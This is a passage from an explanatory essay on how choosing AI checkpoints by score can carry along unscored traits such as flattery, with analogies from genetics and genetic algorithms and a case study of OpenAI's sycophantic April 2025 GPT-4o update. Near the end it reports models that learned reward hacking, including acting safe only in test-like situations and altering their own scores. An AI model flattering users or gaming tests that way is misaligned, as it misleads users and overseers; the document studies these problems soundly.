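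A single choice also cannot move many unrelated traits far. If ten traits are uncorrelated with one another, the squares of their correlations with the score add up to at most 1. If the ten correlations are equal, each is at most 0.32, and choosing the best of ten candidates moves each trait by at most 0.49 standard deviations.

### Correlation along a single run

So far the candidates have been independent, like models from separate training runs. Checkpoints from a single run are not independent, so their correlations are much harder to interpret.

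*Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* (Xie and Zhu, 2026) studies series in which each value equals the last plus a random step. Two unrelated series of this kind can still be strongly correlated, because each tends to wander away from its starting point, and they often wander in the same direction or in opposite directions. The correlation between two long unrelated series has a variance of about 0.241 (a standard deviation of 0.49), and making the series longer does not reduce it. For a hundred pairs of independent observations, the standard deviation would be about 0.1.

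Measuring correlation by rank does not solve the problem. Xie and Zhu prove that the two most common rank correlations, Spearman's and Kendall's, also fail to settle at zero. With 2,000 observations, any Spearman coefficient beyond ±0.044 is significant under the usual test, but the coefficient has a standard deviation of about 0.47, so the result will nearly always be significant even though no relation exists.

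Unlike a random walk, real training has steps with a direction, and they usually shrink towards the end. But scores and traits still drift from checkpoint to checkpoint, so the same caution applies. Chance would produce a correlation as strong as the invented run's 0.82 about 0.3% of the time if the ten pairs were independent, but successive checkpoints are not. Comparing the changes between neighbouring checkpoints removes much of the drift. In the invented run, the nine changes in score and the nine changes in flattery have a correlation of 0.49. Even if the changes were independent, chance would produce a correlation that strong nearly one time in five.

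A coincidental correlation between score and flattery still affects what users receive in that particular run. The checkpoint with the highest score is more flattering than average, and users get its flattery whatever the reason for the correlation. But in the next run score and flattery may drift in opposite directions, and choosing the highest-scoring checkpoint will then lower flattery. Over many runs the average effect is zero. Similarly, the expected change in a neutral gene variant's frequency is zero before a beneficial mutation arises beside it or beside its rival.

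A shared trend is different, because it can recur in every run. If longer training makes a model both more accurate and more flattering, the two will correlate in run after run without either affecting the other. Choosing the top scorer then mostly means choosing how long to train. How much flattery this adds depends on which checkpoint the developer would otherwise have used. In the invented run, the top scorer's rate of agreement with users' wrong answers is 11 percentage points higher than a random checkpoint's, but only 6 points higher than that of the last checkpoint, which many developers would keep by default. If a run's score rises to the end, the top scorer is the last checkpoint, so choosing by score adds no flattery relative to that default.

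A developer could separate the effect of training time from other causes by running the same training with many random seeds and comparing the models at the same step. If the runs that score higher at step 900 also flatter more, training time does not explain the correlation, and choosing the highest-scoring run will raise flattery by about *ρσ<sub>y</sub>e*(*N*). If the correlation disappears, it came from the trend over training, and stopping earlier would reduce both flattery and accuracy.

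Correlation between candidates also makes the pool effectively smaller. Finch (2019), in *Moments of Maximum*, calculates the expected maximum of a few successive values in a normal series where each value correlates with the one before. For three independent values it is 0.85 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours it falls to 0.30, and it approaches zero as the correlation approaches 1. If instead every pair of candidates has the same correlation *c*, the expected maximum is $\sqrt{1-c}\;e(N)$. With *c* = 0.75, ten candidates give 0.77, less than three independent ones. These figures are in units of the standard deviation across many runs. A standard deviation measured within one run already excludes whatever its checkpoints have in common.

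### When part of the score is luck

A test with a limited number of questions gives each candidate a score that is partly luck. Let the candidates' true scores have a standard deviation of *a*, and let the test add independent errors with a standard deviation of *b*. The measured score then has a weaker correlation with the trait than the true score does, and the expected shift becomes

$$\rho\,\sigma_y\,e(N)\,\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}.$$

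Skufca and ben-Avraham show that noise reduces the true gain in quality by the same factor. They conclude that a hiring committee may as well pick a candidate at random if the candidates barely differ or the interviewers can barely tell them apart.

On a test of 500 questions that the models answer about 70% correctly, the standard error of a score is 2.05 percentage points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the factor is 0.70, and the shift for *ρ* = 0.3 and ten candidates falls from 0.46 to 0.32 standard deviations. With 5,000 questions, the shift would be 0.44.

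The winner's score is also inflated. On the 500-question test, the best of ten will appear to lead the average by 4.4 points, of which only 2.1 are real. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) shows that if the errors are independent and equally large, the largest of ten averages at most 2.12*b*, whatever their distribution. That would limit the expected inflation here to 4.3 points, compared with 2.3 if the errors are normally distributed.

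These figures probably overstate the problem, because developers usually give all candidates the same questions. An unusually hard set lowers every score but leaves the ranking mostly unchanged. Still, luck can account for most of an apparent gain. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, the most accurate checkpoint beat the final one by 1.33 points on the questions used to choose it, but by only 0.05 points on other questions.

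If the differences in score were due only to luck, the winner would be a random draw from the pool. Better tests therefore increase both the gain in quality and the effect on an unscored trait. In the apple breeders' formula, too, a more accurate trial spreads the predictions for the candidates further apart, which makes the correlated response larger.

If the score comes from an AI judge that overrates agreeable answers, its errors favour flattering models, and asking more questions will not remove this bias. The score then rewards flattery directly, and the correlation *ρ* should include that reward.

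### When the score counts the trait

An obvious remedy is to add a test of flattery to the average. Whether this works depends on how much weight the test has. Let *B* be the combined contribution of the other tests, *z* the rate of flattery, and *w* the weight of the flattery test, so that the score is *B* − *wz*. Choosing on this score raises flattery if the two have a positive covariance:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(B-wz,\,z)=\rho\,\sigma_B\,\sigma_z-w\,\sigma_z^2>0,$$

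where *ρ* is now the correlation between *B* and *z*. Dividing by *σ<sub>z</sub>*<sup>2</sup> gives the condition

$$\frac{\rho\,\sigma_B}{\sigma_z}>w.$$

Suppose the developer averages ten tests with equal weights, one of them for flattery, so that *w* is 0.1. Let *σ<sub>B</sub>* be 2 points, *σ<sub>z</sub>* 4 points and *ρ* 0.5. The left side is then 0.5 × 2/4 = 0.25, which is more than 0.1, so the developer ends up, on average, with a more flattering model than a random choice would give, even though the score penalises flattery. The table shows the expected effects of choosing the best of ten independent candidates at several weights, with *B* unchanged.

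| Weight of flattery, *w* | Change in flattery (points) | Gain on the other tests, *B* (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3.1 | +3.1 |
| 0.1 | +2.0 | +3.0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | +2.7 |
| 0.5 | −3.1 | +1.5 |

Giving the flattery test a weight of 0.1 removes about a third of the increase in flattery. A weight of 0.25 removes all of it but lowers the expected gain on the other tests by 0.4 points. If the weights must add up to one, the flattery test needs about 22% of the total to remove the whole increase, more than twice its share under equal weighting. Even then, the winner is on average as flattering as the pool.

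Measurement error can lead a developer to set the weight too low. Suppose the flattery test has only about 130 prompts, so its standard error is 4 points, the same as the true standard deviation among the candidates. The measured variance is then twice the true variance. A developer who calculates the required weight from measured values will get 0.125 instead of 0.25, and flattery will still rise.

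Breeders have worked with such scores since the 1930s. *The statistical theory of linear selection indices from phenotypic to genomic selection* (Cerón-Rojas and Crossa, 2022) reviews the method. A breeder combines an animal's or plant's measured traits into one index, which is meant to predict total merit, the sum of the traits' breeding values weighted by their economic importance. A trait can therefore get worse while total merit improves, which is reasonable if the weights are right. A constrained index also requires certain traits to change by a set amount, which may be zero. In the example above, the weight of 0.25 imposes this requirement on flattery.

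It is hard to know what the weights should be. Cerón-Rojas and Crossa report that there is no general method for assigning economic weights, which can vary over time and from place to place. Averaging benchmarks with equal weights leaves the question unanswered. A weight of 0.1 is correct only if one point of flattery does as much harm as one point on any other test does good. If flattery does more harm than that, the average will favour models that the developer would reject on reflection.

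The same condition applies to rewards in training. Soubki and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that developers could subtract *λ* times an unwanted trait's score from the reward. In the earlier example of four possible answers, the covariance between correctness and compliments was 0.15, and the variance of compliments was 0.25. If each update changes an answer's probability in proportion to how far its reward is above or below the average, a *λ* below 0.15/0.25 = 0.6 slows the rise of compliments without stopping it. Correct answers earn a reward of 1, so a penalty of 0.6 removes more than half the reward for a correct answer that opens with a compliment.

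### Copying a checkpoint whole

In genetic terms, a copied checkpoint is a clone with complete linkage, so it keeps every trait that accompanied the winning skill, including untested habits, whether useful or harmful. Selection depends only on the traits' net effect on the score, just as selection on a beneficial and a harmful mutation that are always inherited together depends on their net effect on fitness.

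As in genetics, complete linkage does not by itself make a trait more common. If flattery is uncorrelated with the score, the chosen checkpoint keeps whatever flattery it has, but the choice does not favour flattering checkpoints. Linkage matters in a population because it preserves associations over many generations. Choosing one checkpoint happens only once, so there is no decay for linkage to prevent.

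Choosing a checkpoint is also faster than a selective sweep. A sweep can take hundreds of generations, which gives recombination time to separate the beneficial variant from a harmful neighbour. When a developer chooses one checkpoint out of ten, that checkpoint goes from a tenth of the pool to all of it in a single step. If no checkpoint in the pool has the skill without the flattery, the choice cannot produce one.

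The cells of a spreading yeast lineage keep mutating, but copies of a released model are identical and do not compete. However many people use them, their tendency to flatter stays the same unless the developer trains the model further.

The checkpoints of one run are also ancestors and descendants of each other, unlike the competing clones in a yeast flask. They resemble samples that a biologist has frozen from a single lineage at different times. Picking the best sample shows when that lineage did best on the test, but no lineages competed, so flattery could not have helped or accompanied a winner. A choice among separate runs is closer to the genetic case, because the candidates developed independently and could have combined skill and flattery in different ways.

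Because copying keeps everything together, a single choice cannot tell hitchhiking from pleiotropy. The released model will be equally flattering in either case.

Developers do not always use the winner unchanged. Some average the parameters of several checkpoints, which produces a new model that may flatter more or less than any of them. Others add standing instructions not to flatter, or filter the model's outputs. Even if the parameters are still the winner's, users may then encounter more or less flattery than the test measured. To find out how the choice of checkpoint affected the product, the developer has to measure flattery in the version people will use.

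## What studies of checkpoint and release choices show

No published study appears to have measured the full effect of checkpoint selection on an unscored trait by comparing the winners of many runs with all the checkpoints they were chosen from. The existing evidence is indirect. Several studies measure how much selection improves the score, how often chance determines the choice, or what an average score leaves out. In one well-documented case, an unwanted trait got through a release decision when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025. The update made ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew it within days.

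### Choosing by loss and measuring accuracy

Some studies come close to the full measurement, although they were designed to answer a different question. Developers often rank checkpoints by validation loss, which for a language model is higher when the model assigns lower probability to the reference answers in a held-out set. If researchers pick the checkpoint with the lowest loss and then test its accuracy, accuracy serves as the unscored trait.

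*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* made this comparison in 75 runs. The models had between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and learned to imitate written solutions, mostly to mathematics problems. Each run saved 10, 11 or 31 checkpoints. The checkpoint with the lowest loss was on average 0.76 percentage points less accurate than the last checkpoint of the same run (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.32). Selecting on one measure therefore worsened another. But loss and accuracy both concern the same skill, so we cannot infer from this result whether selection would increase or reduce flattery.

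The study also tried two rules for choosing a checkpoint from the model's own answers. One picks the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on held-out questions. The other picks the checkpoint whose answers most often match the most common answer among all the run's checkpoints, so it needs no answer key. The table compares the accuracy of each rule's choice with that of the last checkpoint, in percentage points, on questions not used to make the choice.

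| Rule for choosing | 60 mathematics runs | 12 commonsense runs |
|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | +0.01 | +0.09 |
| Most agreement | +0.15 | +0.12 |
| Lowest loss | −0.70 | −0.96 |

Only the two figures for loss differ clearly from zero. Increasing the number of held-out questions from 32 to about 310 improved the mathematics checkpoint chosen for accuracy by 0.32 points, and increasing it from 32 to 1,024 improved the commonsense one by 0.87 points. But even then, the chosen checkpoints were only about as good as the last one. Results also varied a good deal around the averages. Choosing by accuracy beat keeping the last checkpoint in 9 of the 19 mathematics set-ups and did worse in the other 10.

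A developer can change a model's unscored traits by switching checkpoints without improving its accuracy. If flattery rises steadily during a training run, every earlier checkpoint flatters less than the last one, so choosing by score can lower flattery relative to keeping the last checkpoint but cannot raise it.

Chance may also explain much of the 3.5-point gap between the best and worst checkpoints of a typical run. Suppose ten equally good checkpoints answer the same 500 questions, average 70% right, and mostly fail on the same ones (a correlation of 0.7 between any two checkpoints' results). Chance alone would produce a gap about as wide. Some of the real gap must come from models improving during training, but its size is a poor guide to how much a developer can gain by choosing among checkpoints.

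These were short runs on small datasets, with at most 756 training steps. The study did not compare separate runs with different settings, which may differ more.

The shortfall can be far larger when the selection measure is poorly suited to the goal. Apicella and colleagues trained simple networks on 26 datasets of tabular records and a deeper network, ResNet-50, on two image collections. They recorded performance after every epoch (one pass through the training data), then calculated how far each chosen checkpoint fell short of the best one in the run. For image networks trained with cross-entropy, the most common loss function for classifiers, the worst 5% of checkpoints chosen by validation cross-entropy fell short of the best accuracy by at least 18.3% of its value. Choosing by validation accuracy reduced that figure to 1.8%.

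The ranking of the measures could reverse when the same measure also decided when to stop training. On the tabular data, Apicella and colleagues compared cross-entropy with macro-F1, which gives rare classes as much weight as common ones. Macro-F1 did better when checkpoints from the whole run were available. The worst 5% of cases then had shortfalls of at least 17.1% with macro-F1 and 31.2% with cross-entropy. When training stopped after 20 epochs without improvement, those figures were 43.4% and 33.5%. If a measure stays level for a while, training can end before the better checkpoints exist, and the developer then gets whatever other traits the undertrained model has.

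All these shortfalls are somewhat too large because they are measured against the best of many test results, up to 20,000 on the tabular data, and that best result is partly luck. Apicella and colleagues used no language models, so their results show that the choice of measure can matter a great deal, but not how much it matters for a chatbot.

### Tests too small to rank the candidates

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a project in which a small test gave misleading results. Verma was training a search agent, a four-billion-parameter model that answers questions using a search tool. At first, the project chose checkpoints using about 36 questions from each dataset. For an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error on 36 questions is about 16 points either way.

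The best checkpoint had scored 66.7% on one set of trivia questions and 41.7% on a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine. On 500 questions from each set, the same model scored 55.6% and 35.0%. Checkpoints of similar quality changed places in the ranking. Verma concludes that the project had been picking the luckier checkpoint rather than the better one, even though the ranking looked clean every time. The larger differences remained, and the version of the agent that had looked best was still the best of its family.

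If one checkpoint is truly five points better than another and each answers its own set of 36 questions, the better one scores higher only about two times in three. With 500 questions each, it scores higher about 94% of the time. Verma recommends 500 questions for choosing a checkpoint, with a margin of error of 4.4 points for a single score. The margin for the difference between two scores is about 6.2 points when the checkpoints answer separate questions, but smaller when they answer the same ones.

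Adding more questions does not remove every source of error. Two evaluations of the same version, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave overall averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, a gap too wide to be explained by sampling error. Verma suspects a difference in the question files, the description of the search tool, the code that extracts the answer, the saved copy of the model or the state of the search index, but has not determined which. If a developer tested candidates with slightly different set-ups, those differences could affect which one was chosen without the developer knowing.

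Noise this large also reduces the expected shift in an unscored trait. If the candidates' true scores have a standard deviation of two points, choosing by a 36-question test shifts flattery, on average, less than a quarter as much as choosing by a perfect test would.

### What an average leaves out

Even an exact test score may not determine how a model behaves outside the test. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). In one experiment, they trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on pixelated versions of the images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

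Picking the top scorer of the 50 would gain about 0.2 points on the standard test. Performance on pixelated images, the unrewarded trait here, varies widely among the models, so the chosen model's performance on them would be largely a matter of luck, unless it happened to correlate with the tiny differences in score. A developer who relies on the score alone has no reason to prefer one seed to another and no warning that the seeds differ on this trait.

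A model with a higher average score can do worse on a trait that isn't scored separately, such as accuracy within a small group. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2020), Shiori Sagawa and colleagues trained models to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Ordinary training gave an accuracy of about 95% overall but only 41% for blond men, who were rare in the data. A method that concentrates on the group with the highest error reached about 88% for its worst group but 92% overall, so a developer choosing by average accuracy would keep the ordinarily trained model.

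Badr Youbi Idrissi and colleagues followed this up in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2022). They found that balancing the training data did about as well as more elaborate methods, and that knowing which group each example belongs to mattered much more for choosing a model than for training it. Good candidates were available, but a developer needed the group results to find them. This is evidence that the choice itself has consequences. Errors on blond men do lower the average, though too little to change the decision, so this is not hitchhiking in the strict sense.

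Averages can also treat many harmless errors as worse than one disastrous error. *RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) studies how to choose checkpoints for robots that learn by imitating demonstrations. Trying every checkpoint on a real robot takes a long time, so developers often compare the actions each one predicts with those in held-out demonstrations and average the differences. In the paper's hypothetical example, a robot that follows the demonstration almost perfectly but makes one large mistake and breaks a cup can have a lower average error than a robot that is slightly off throughout but completes the task.

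Researchers added noise to a trained robot's movements in simulation, either a little throughout or more at critical moments, such as when it lined up a lid with a box. Each change increased the mean squared error by about 2.5%. Over 50 attempts from the same starting positions, the success rate fell by 4 percentage points with the constant noise and by 40 points with the noise at critical moments.

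Kim and colleagues then measured how well different criteria rank real checkpoints. They trained simulated robots on eight tasks, with ten seeds per task and 12 checkpoints per run, and tested each checkpoint 200 times. Ranking by mean squared error on held-out demonstrations had an average correlation of −0.22 with ranking by success (interval −0.62 to 0.20). It never ranked the most successful checkpoint first, and the success rate of its top choice fell short of the best checkpoint's by about half the gap between the best and worst in the run. Ranking by the training loss, measured on the same demonstrations, had a correlation of 0.52.

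Their own criterion, RACE, reached 0.83. It scores each step between 0 and 1, ignoring deviations no larger than those normally found among successful demonstrations at similar moments. It then takes a running product of the scores, so an early failure reduces the credit for every later step. If five steps score 1, 1, 0.2, 1 and 1, the plain average is 0.84, but the running products are 1, 1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, which average 0.52.

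Kim and colleagues confirmed the advantage in 1,800 trials on a real robot arm. The usual averages ranked checkpoints nearly backwards for one type of robot model but were moderately useful for another. RACE needs some tuning, and its average correlation in simulation fell from 0.80 to 0.69 when every task used the same settings.

Chatbot benchmarks also average over many prompts, but their prompts are usually independent, so one bad answer does not spoil the next the way a robot's mistake can. As with robots, though, the average does not show how serious each mistake is. On a test that counts agreement, a model that agrees with a dangerous medical plan once in a hundred conversations loses one point, the same as a model that agrees once with a wrong claim about the capital of Australia.

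Accuracy also doesn't measure how a model reaches its answers. Verma found that without a penalty for wasted searches, the agent sent far more queries than it needed, many of them near-duplicates, and was no more accurate. A developer choosing by accuracy could not distinguish an agent that searches twice from one that searches ten times. To see the difference, Verma logged each session and checked whether the agent had searched at all, repeated itself, and based its answer on what it found.

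The extra searching looks like a hitchhiking trait, but Verma's explanation is that more searches occasionally help and rarely hurt. In that case, selection would favour searching directly, though weakly. Limiting the number of searches and measuring the reward again would distinguish hitchhiking from weak direct selection.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (ICML 2026) reports a similar pattern when training is deliberately flawed. The researchers built four training environments with loopholes that a language model could exploit for reward, and the models often learned to exploit them without being told to. Some behaved safely only in situations that resembled tests, some overstated their confidence in their answers, some copied text to do better on an automatic measure, and some altered a score that the environment let them change. In some cases the ordinary performance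 score stayed level or rose as the shortcut became more common. Some shortcuts also transferred to a limited extent to other tasks, and passed to student models that imitated the model that had learned them.

These shortcuts spread in training because they earned reward, so they are reward hacking and not hitchhiking. They could still hitchhike when a developer later chooses a checkpoint. If the ordinary score and the shortcut both rise during a run, a developer who keeps the top-scoring checkpoint will tend to keep one with more of the shortcut. The shortcut is a hitchhiker only if it does not itself raise the score. Copying text may raise an automatic measure directly, but overstating confidence does not help on a test that checks only whether answers are right, so it could be selected along with the skill that does help. The experiments did not test selection among checkpoints, but they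 show that a steady or rising score is no evidence that a model has stayed free of such habits.

### The GPT-4o update

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI chose among candidates for the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The New York Times investigation is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many versions with slightly different training recipes. The company kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and compared them in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users. Users preferred the answers of one version, known as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

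The second of OpenAI's two public accounts, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is similar. Before launch, the model generally did well on fixed sets of test questions on mathematics, programming, conversation, personality and general usefulness, and A/B tests seemed to show that people liked it. But some of the experienced staff who talk to every new model before launch said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style.

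The two sources differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss that problem. Both accounts may be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results, but the employees' account makes the release look less like an oversight.

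None of the tests that counted towards a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related subjects, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Sycophancy was measurable, because the rival company Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. Without such a test in its release process, OpenAI had to weigh good results on other measures against a few people's impressions, and it chose to rely on the results.

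The update reached all users on Friday, 25 April. People soon complained of absurd praise, and by Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that come before every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised changes to its training methods and system prompts and more user testing before release. In its second, it said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over issues such as deception, unreliability or personality, even when the A/B results look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase and said it would publish the known limitations of each update.

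In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users. His message linked to a list of goals, including raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Whether the flattery hitchhiked

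Training probably rewarded the flattery directly. The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI acknowledges that such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Employees who examined HH afterwards also concluded that its training had given too much weight to the conversations users liked. Flattery would still count as a hitchhiker under Soubki and colleagues' broad definition, since nobody at OpenAI asked for it, but not under the strict definition, because it helped to earn the reward.

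This diagnosis is plausible but unproven. OpenAI called it an early assessment and also mentioned changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but each may have added to the flattery once they were combined. To establish the cause, OpenAI would have to retrain the model without the new reward and measure sycophancy again, and it has published no such comparison.

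The A/B test is harder to classify. Users may have preferred HH because it flattered them, or because it was better in other ways and also happened to flatter them. The first explanation, direct selection, is more likely because OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings among its measures in A/B tests as well as in training. Any bias in those ratings towards agreeable answers would have affected both. The strongest evidence against direct selection is that many users objected to the flattery after the release. But the people who complained in public may not resemble those in the test, and users may enjoy praise in one conversation but find it irritating after a weekend.

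OpenAI could have tested how much of HH's lead depended on flattery. On Sunday night it wrote a system prompt meant to make HH flatter less, and the model was otherwise the same. It could have given one group of users the original HH and another group HH with the new prompt. If HH had kept its whole lead with the new prompt, the flattery would have been a hitchhiker in the choice of HH. If the lead had disappeared, users would have been choosing the flattery itself, provided the new prompt had not made the model worse in other ways.

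The best candidate for strict hitchhiking is OpenAI's decision to return to GG, a version from late March that Hill and Valentino-DeVries report was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had complained in public that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too flattering, and GG was one of them. OpenAI could have gone back further, but it did not want to lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and programming. It chose GG for those skills and got the flattery as well. Flattering users does not help a model solve equations, and GPT-5 later combined strong skills with less flattery, so the two were probably separable in principle, though not among the finished versions OpenAI had at the time.

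No published measurements of sycophancy exist for GG or the version before it, so the size of the effect is unknown. The decision left the trait in place while GG served hundreds of millions of people a day, though an older version might have had less of it. Altman's remark suggests that the company knew about the flattery and judged that the skills mattered more.

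## When the chosen model seeds the next

A developer can withdraw a flattering model, as OpenAI did, but if it has already trained the next candidates from that model, they start out flattering too. When a developer repeatedly copies the winner, varies the copies and chooses again, small shifts can add up to a large one.

### Five rounds of choosing

Suppose a developer starts with a model that agrees with 29% of users' wrong answers. The developer trains ten candidates from it, keeps the top scorer, and repeats the process from that model, for five rounds in total. In each round, the candidates' rates of this flattery vary around their parent's rate with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points and have a correlation of 0.3 with the score. By the formula for a single choice, each round adds about 2.8 points on average, which brings the average rate to 43% after five rounds.

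The developer has tested 50 models by then. Training all 50 from the original model and choosing once would have added only about 4 points, and the developer would need tens of trillions of candidates to match the five rounds with a single choice. Repeating the selection also makes the direction of change more predictable. After one round, about a third of winners flatter less than the original model, but after five rounds only about one in seven do.

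Copying the winner removes the variation that this process depends on. Ten copies of a winner start out identical, so each round of training has to make them differ again in both flattery and score. The table gives the winner's average flattery under the original assumptions and under two less favourable ones.

| Round | Full spread returns | Spread in flattery halves each round | Training removes a fifth of the excess over 29% |
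|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 29.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |
| 1 | 31.8% | 31.8% | 31.8% |
| 2 | 34.5% | 33.2% | 34.0% |
| 3 | 37.3% | 33.8% | 35.8% |
| 4 | 40.1% | 34.2% | 37.2% |
| 5 | 42.8% | 34.4% | 38.3% |

If the spread keeps halving, flattery never reaches 35%. If the candidates inherit only four fifths of the winner's excess, flattery levels off at about 43%.

The association between flattery and score also has to recur in each round, which is the hardest condition to meet. If it arose by chance in the first round, later models inherit that round's shift in flattery, but later rounds add nothing to it on average. A steady rise in flattery over many rounds therefore suggests that something keeps renewing the association.

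Accidental associations can last longer when the developer keeps several models in each round. A lineage that is both skilled and flattering then keeps competing with the others, and its flattery can spread for several rounds until every model descends from that lineage. Computer scientists saw this in software in the early 1990s.

### Useless bits on the Royal Road

A genetic algorithm searches for good solutions by imitating evolution. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, usually strings of zeros and ones, and makes more copies of those with higher scores. It then occasionally flips bits (mutation) and swaps segments between pairs of strings (crossover, the counterpart of recombination). *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, Forrest and Holland, 1992) introduced a test that should have suited this method perfectly.

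Their strings had 64 bits in eight blocks of eight. A block earned 8 points only if all its bits were ones. Completing both blocks in a designated neighbouring pair earned a bonus of 16, completing either half of the string earned a further 32, and completing the whole string earned a further 64. Crossover was supposed to join finished blocks from different strings, with the intermediate bonuses rewarding progress towards the full 256 points.

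The bonuses for pairs and halves slowed the search. The algorithm took an average of 590 generations to find the perfect string with them and 427 without them. Mitchell and colleagues traced the delay to hitchhiking. A string with a finished pair scored 32 points, against 8 for a string with one finished block, and its descendants nearly filled the population of 128 within a few generations. These descendants often had many zeros in the other half of the string, which displaced blocks that other strings had already finished there. The algorithm then had to find those blocks again.

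These zeros were hitchhikers in the strict sense. Changing one to a one would not have altered the score unless it was the last zero in its block. They spread because they were on the same string as a finished pair, and crossover was slow to remove the zeros nearest that pair. 70% of pairs of parent strings exchanged segments at a single random cut, so the chance of a cut between two adjacent bits was about 1%, and between bits 40 places apart it was 44%.

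The genetic algorithm's result was even more disappointing on a simpler function, which gave points only for the eight separate blocks. In *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest report that it needed an average of 61,334 evaluations to find the perfect string. A program that flipped one random bit at a time, and kept the change unless the score fell, needed 6,179. The genetic algorithm depended on variety among its strings, because crossing two strings with zeros in the same positions reproduces those zeros. The bit-flipping program used a single string, so losing variety could not slow it down.

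Mitchell and colleagues then described an idealised algorithm that avoids hitchhiking. It draws a completely new random string each time. When the string contains a finished block that the algorithm has not found before, it splices that block into a saved string and discards the rest. For *N* blocks of *K* bits, the expected number of evaluations is about

$$2^{K}\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1N\right),$$

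which comes to roughly 700 for eight blocks of eight. The bit-flipping program takes about *N* times as long, since each flip tests a change in only one block.

No one can use the idealised algorithm on a real problem, because it requires knowing in advance which blocks are useful. A real algorithm can approximate it with a large population, frequent crossover, enough mutation to keep variety, and selection slow enough that no string takes over too soon. These requirements conflict, because mutation also breaks finished blocks. In preliminary runs with 2,000 strings, weaker selection and 24 irrelevant bits between blocks, hitchhiking fell significantly and the population kept every type of block. The researchers changed all three conditions together, so the runs do not show how much the spacing helped.

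Crossover can also break up whatever made a parent successful. *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem* (Altenberg, 1995) used the Price equation to make explicit the usual assumption that fit parents have fit offspring.

### Copying and merging neural networks

Population-based training repeatedly selects among neural networks while they are still learning. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues introduced it in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) as a way to tune hyperparameters, the settings that control training, such as the size of each update.

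Several networks train in parallel, each with its own settings. Once a network has trained long enough to have learned something, the program compares its score with the others'. If the score is low, the program replaces the network's parameters and settings with copies of a better network's. It then alters the copied settings at random, or draws new ones, and training resumes. At the end the developer keeps the network with the highest score.

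The copy inherits the better network's untested habits along with its skills. It also inherits settings that may have had nothing to do with the success, although the next step changes them. Each copy has only one parent, so the standard procedure has no recombination. The random changes to the settings resemble mutation, and further training makes the copy's parameters differ from its parent's. Jaderberg and colleagues compare the method to "Lamarckian" algorithms, in which offspring inherit what their parents learned.

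A lineage can take over quickly under these rules. Suppose there are ten networks, and in each round the two lowest scorers are replaced by one copy of each of the two highest. If one network and its descendants always score highest, their number goes from one to two, four, six, eight and ten, so they fill the population in five rounds. Any flattery in the founder reaches all ten unless training removes it. Even if the scores were random, all ten would share a single ancestor after about 40 rounds on average. A trait shared by the whole population is therefore weak evidence that the trait was useful.

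The measure used to decide which models to copy can differ from the one that drives the training updates, though Jaderberg and colleagues say the two should be correlated. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) describes population-based training as greedy because it copies whatever scores well now, even if that leads to worse results later. Good hand-tuned schedules often keep the update size high for much of the run, and population-based training can produce worse networks than these schedules do.

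Evolutionary model merging includes something like recombination. Merging combines the parameters of two or more existing models into a new one, for example by averaging them. In 2024 Takuya Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI used an evolutionary search to merge a Japanese language model with English-language models trained for mathematics. Each candidate was a recipe specifying, among other things, how much of each source model to use in each layer. The program built the merged models, scored them on mathematics questions in Japanese, and tried new recipes similar to the best ones.

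In that search, each round inherits the recipe and rebuilds the model from the same sources, so all the variation comes from new mixtures. A later method from the same company returns merged models to the pool as parents, so later rounds also inherit their parameters.

Genetic recombination can separate a hitchhiking trait from the one being selected, but uniform averaging of two models keeps the traits linked if both change in proportion to the mixture. Suppose one model scores 80% on a test and flatters 40% of the time, while another scores 60% and flatters 20% of the time. An equal average then scores 70% and flatters 30% of the time, and in any other uniform mixture, each point of score gained still adds a point of flattery. Merging can separate the two traits only if they depend on different parts of the network and the recipe mixes those parts differently. A search that scores models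 only on mathematics would find such a recipe by luck.

### Ten generations without selection

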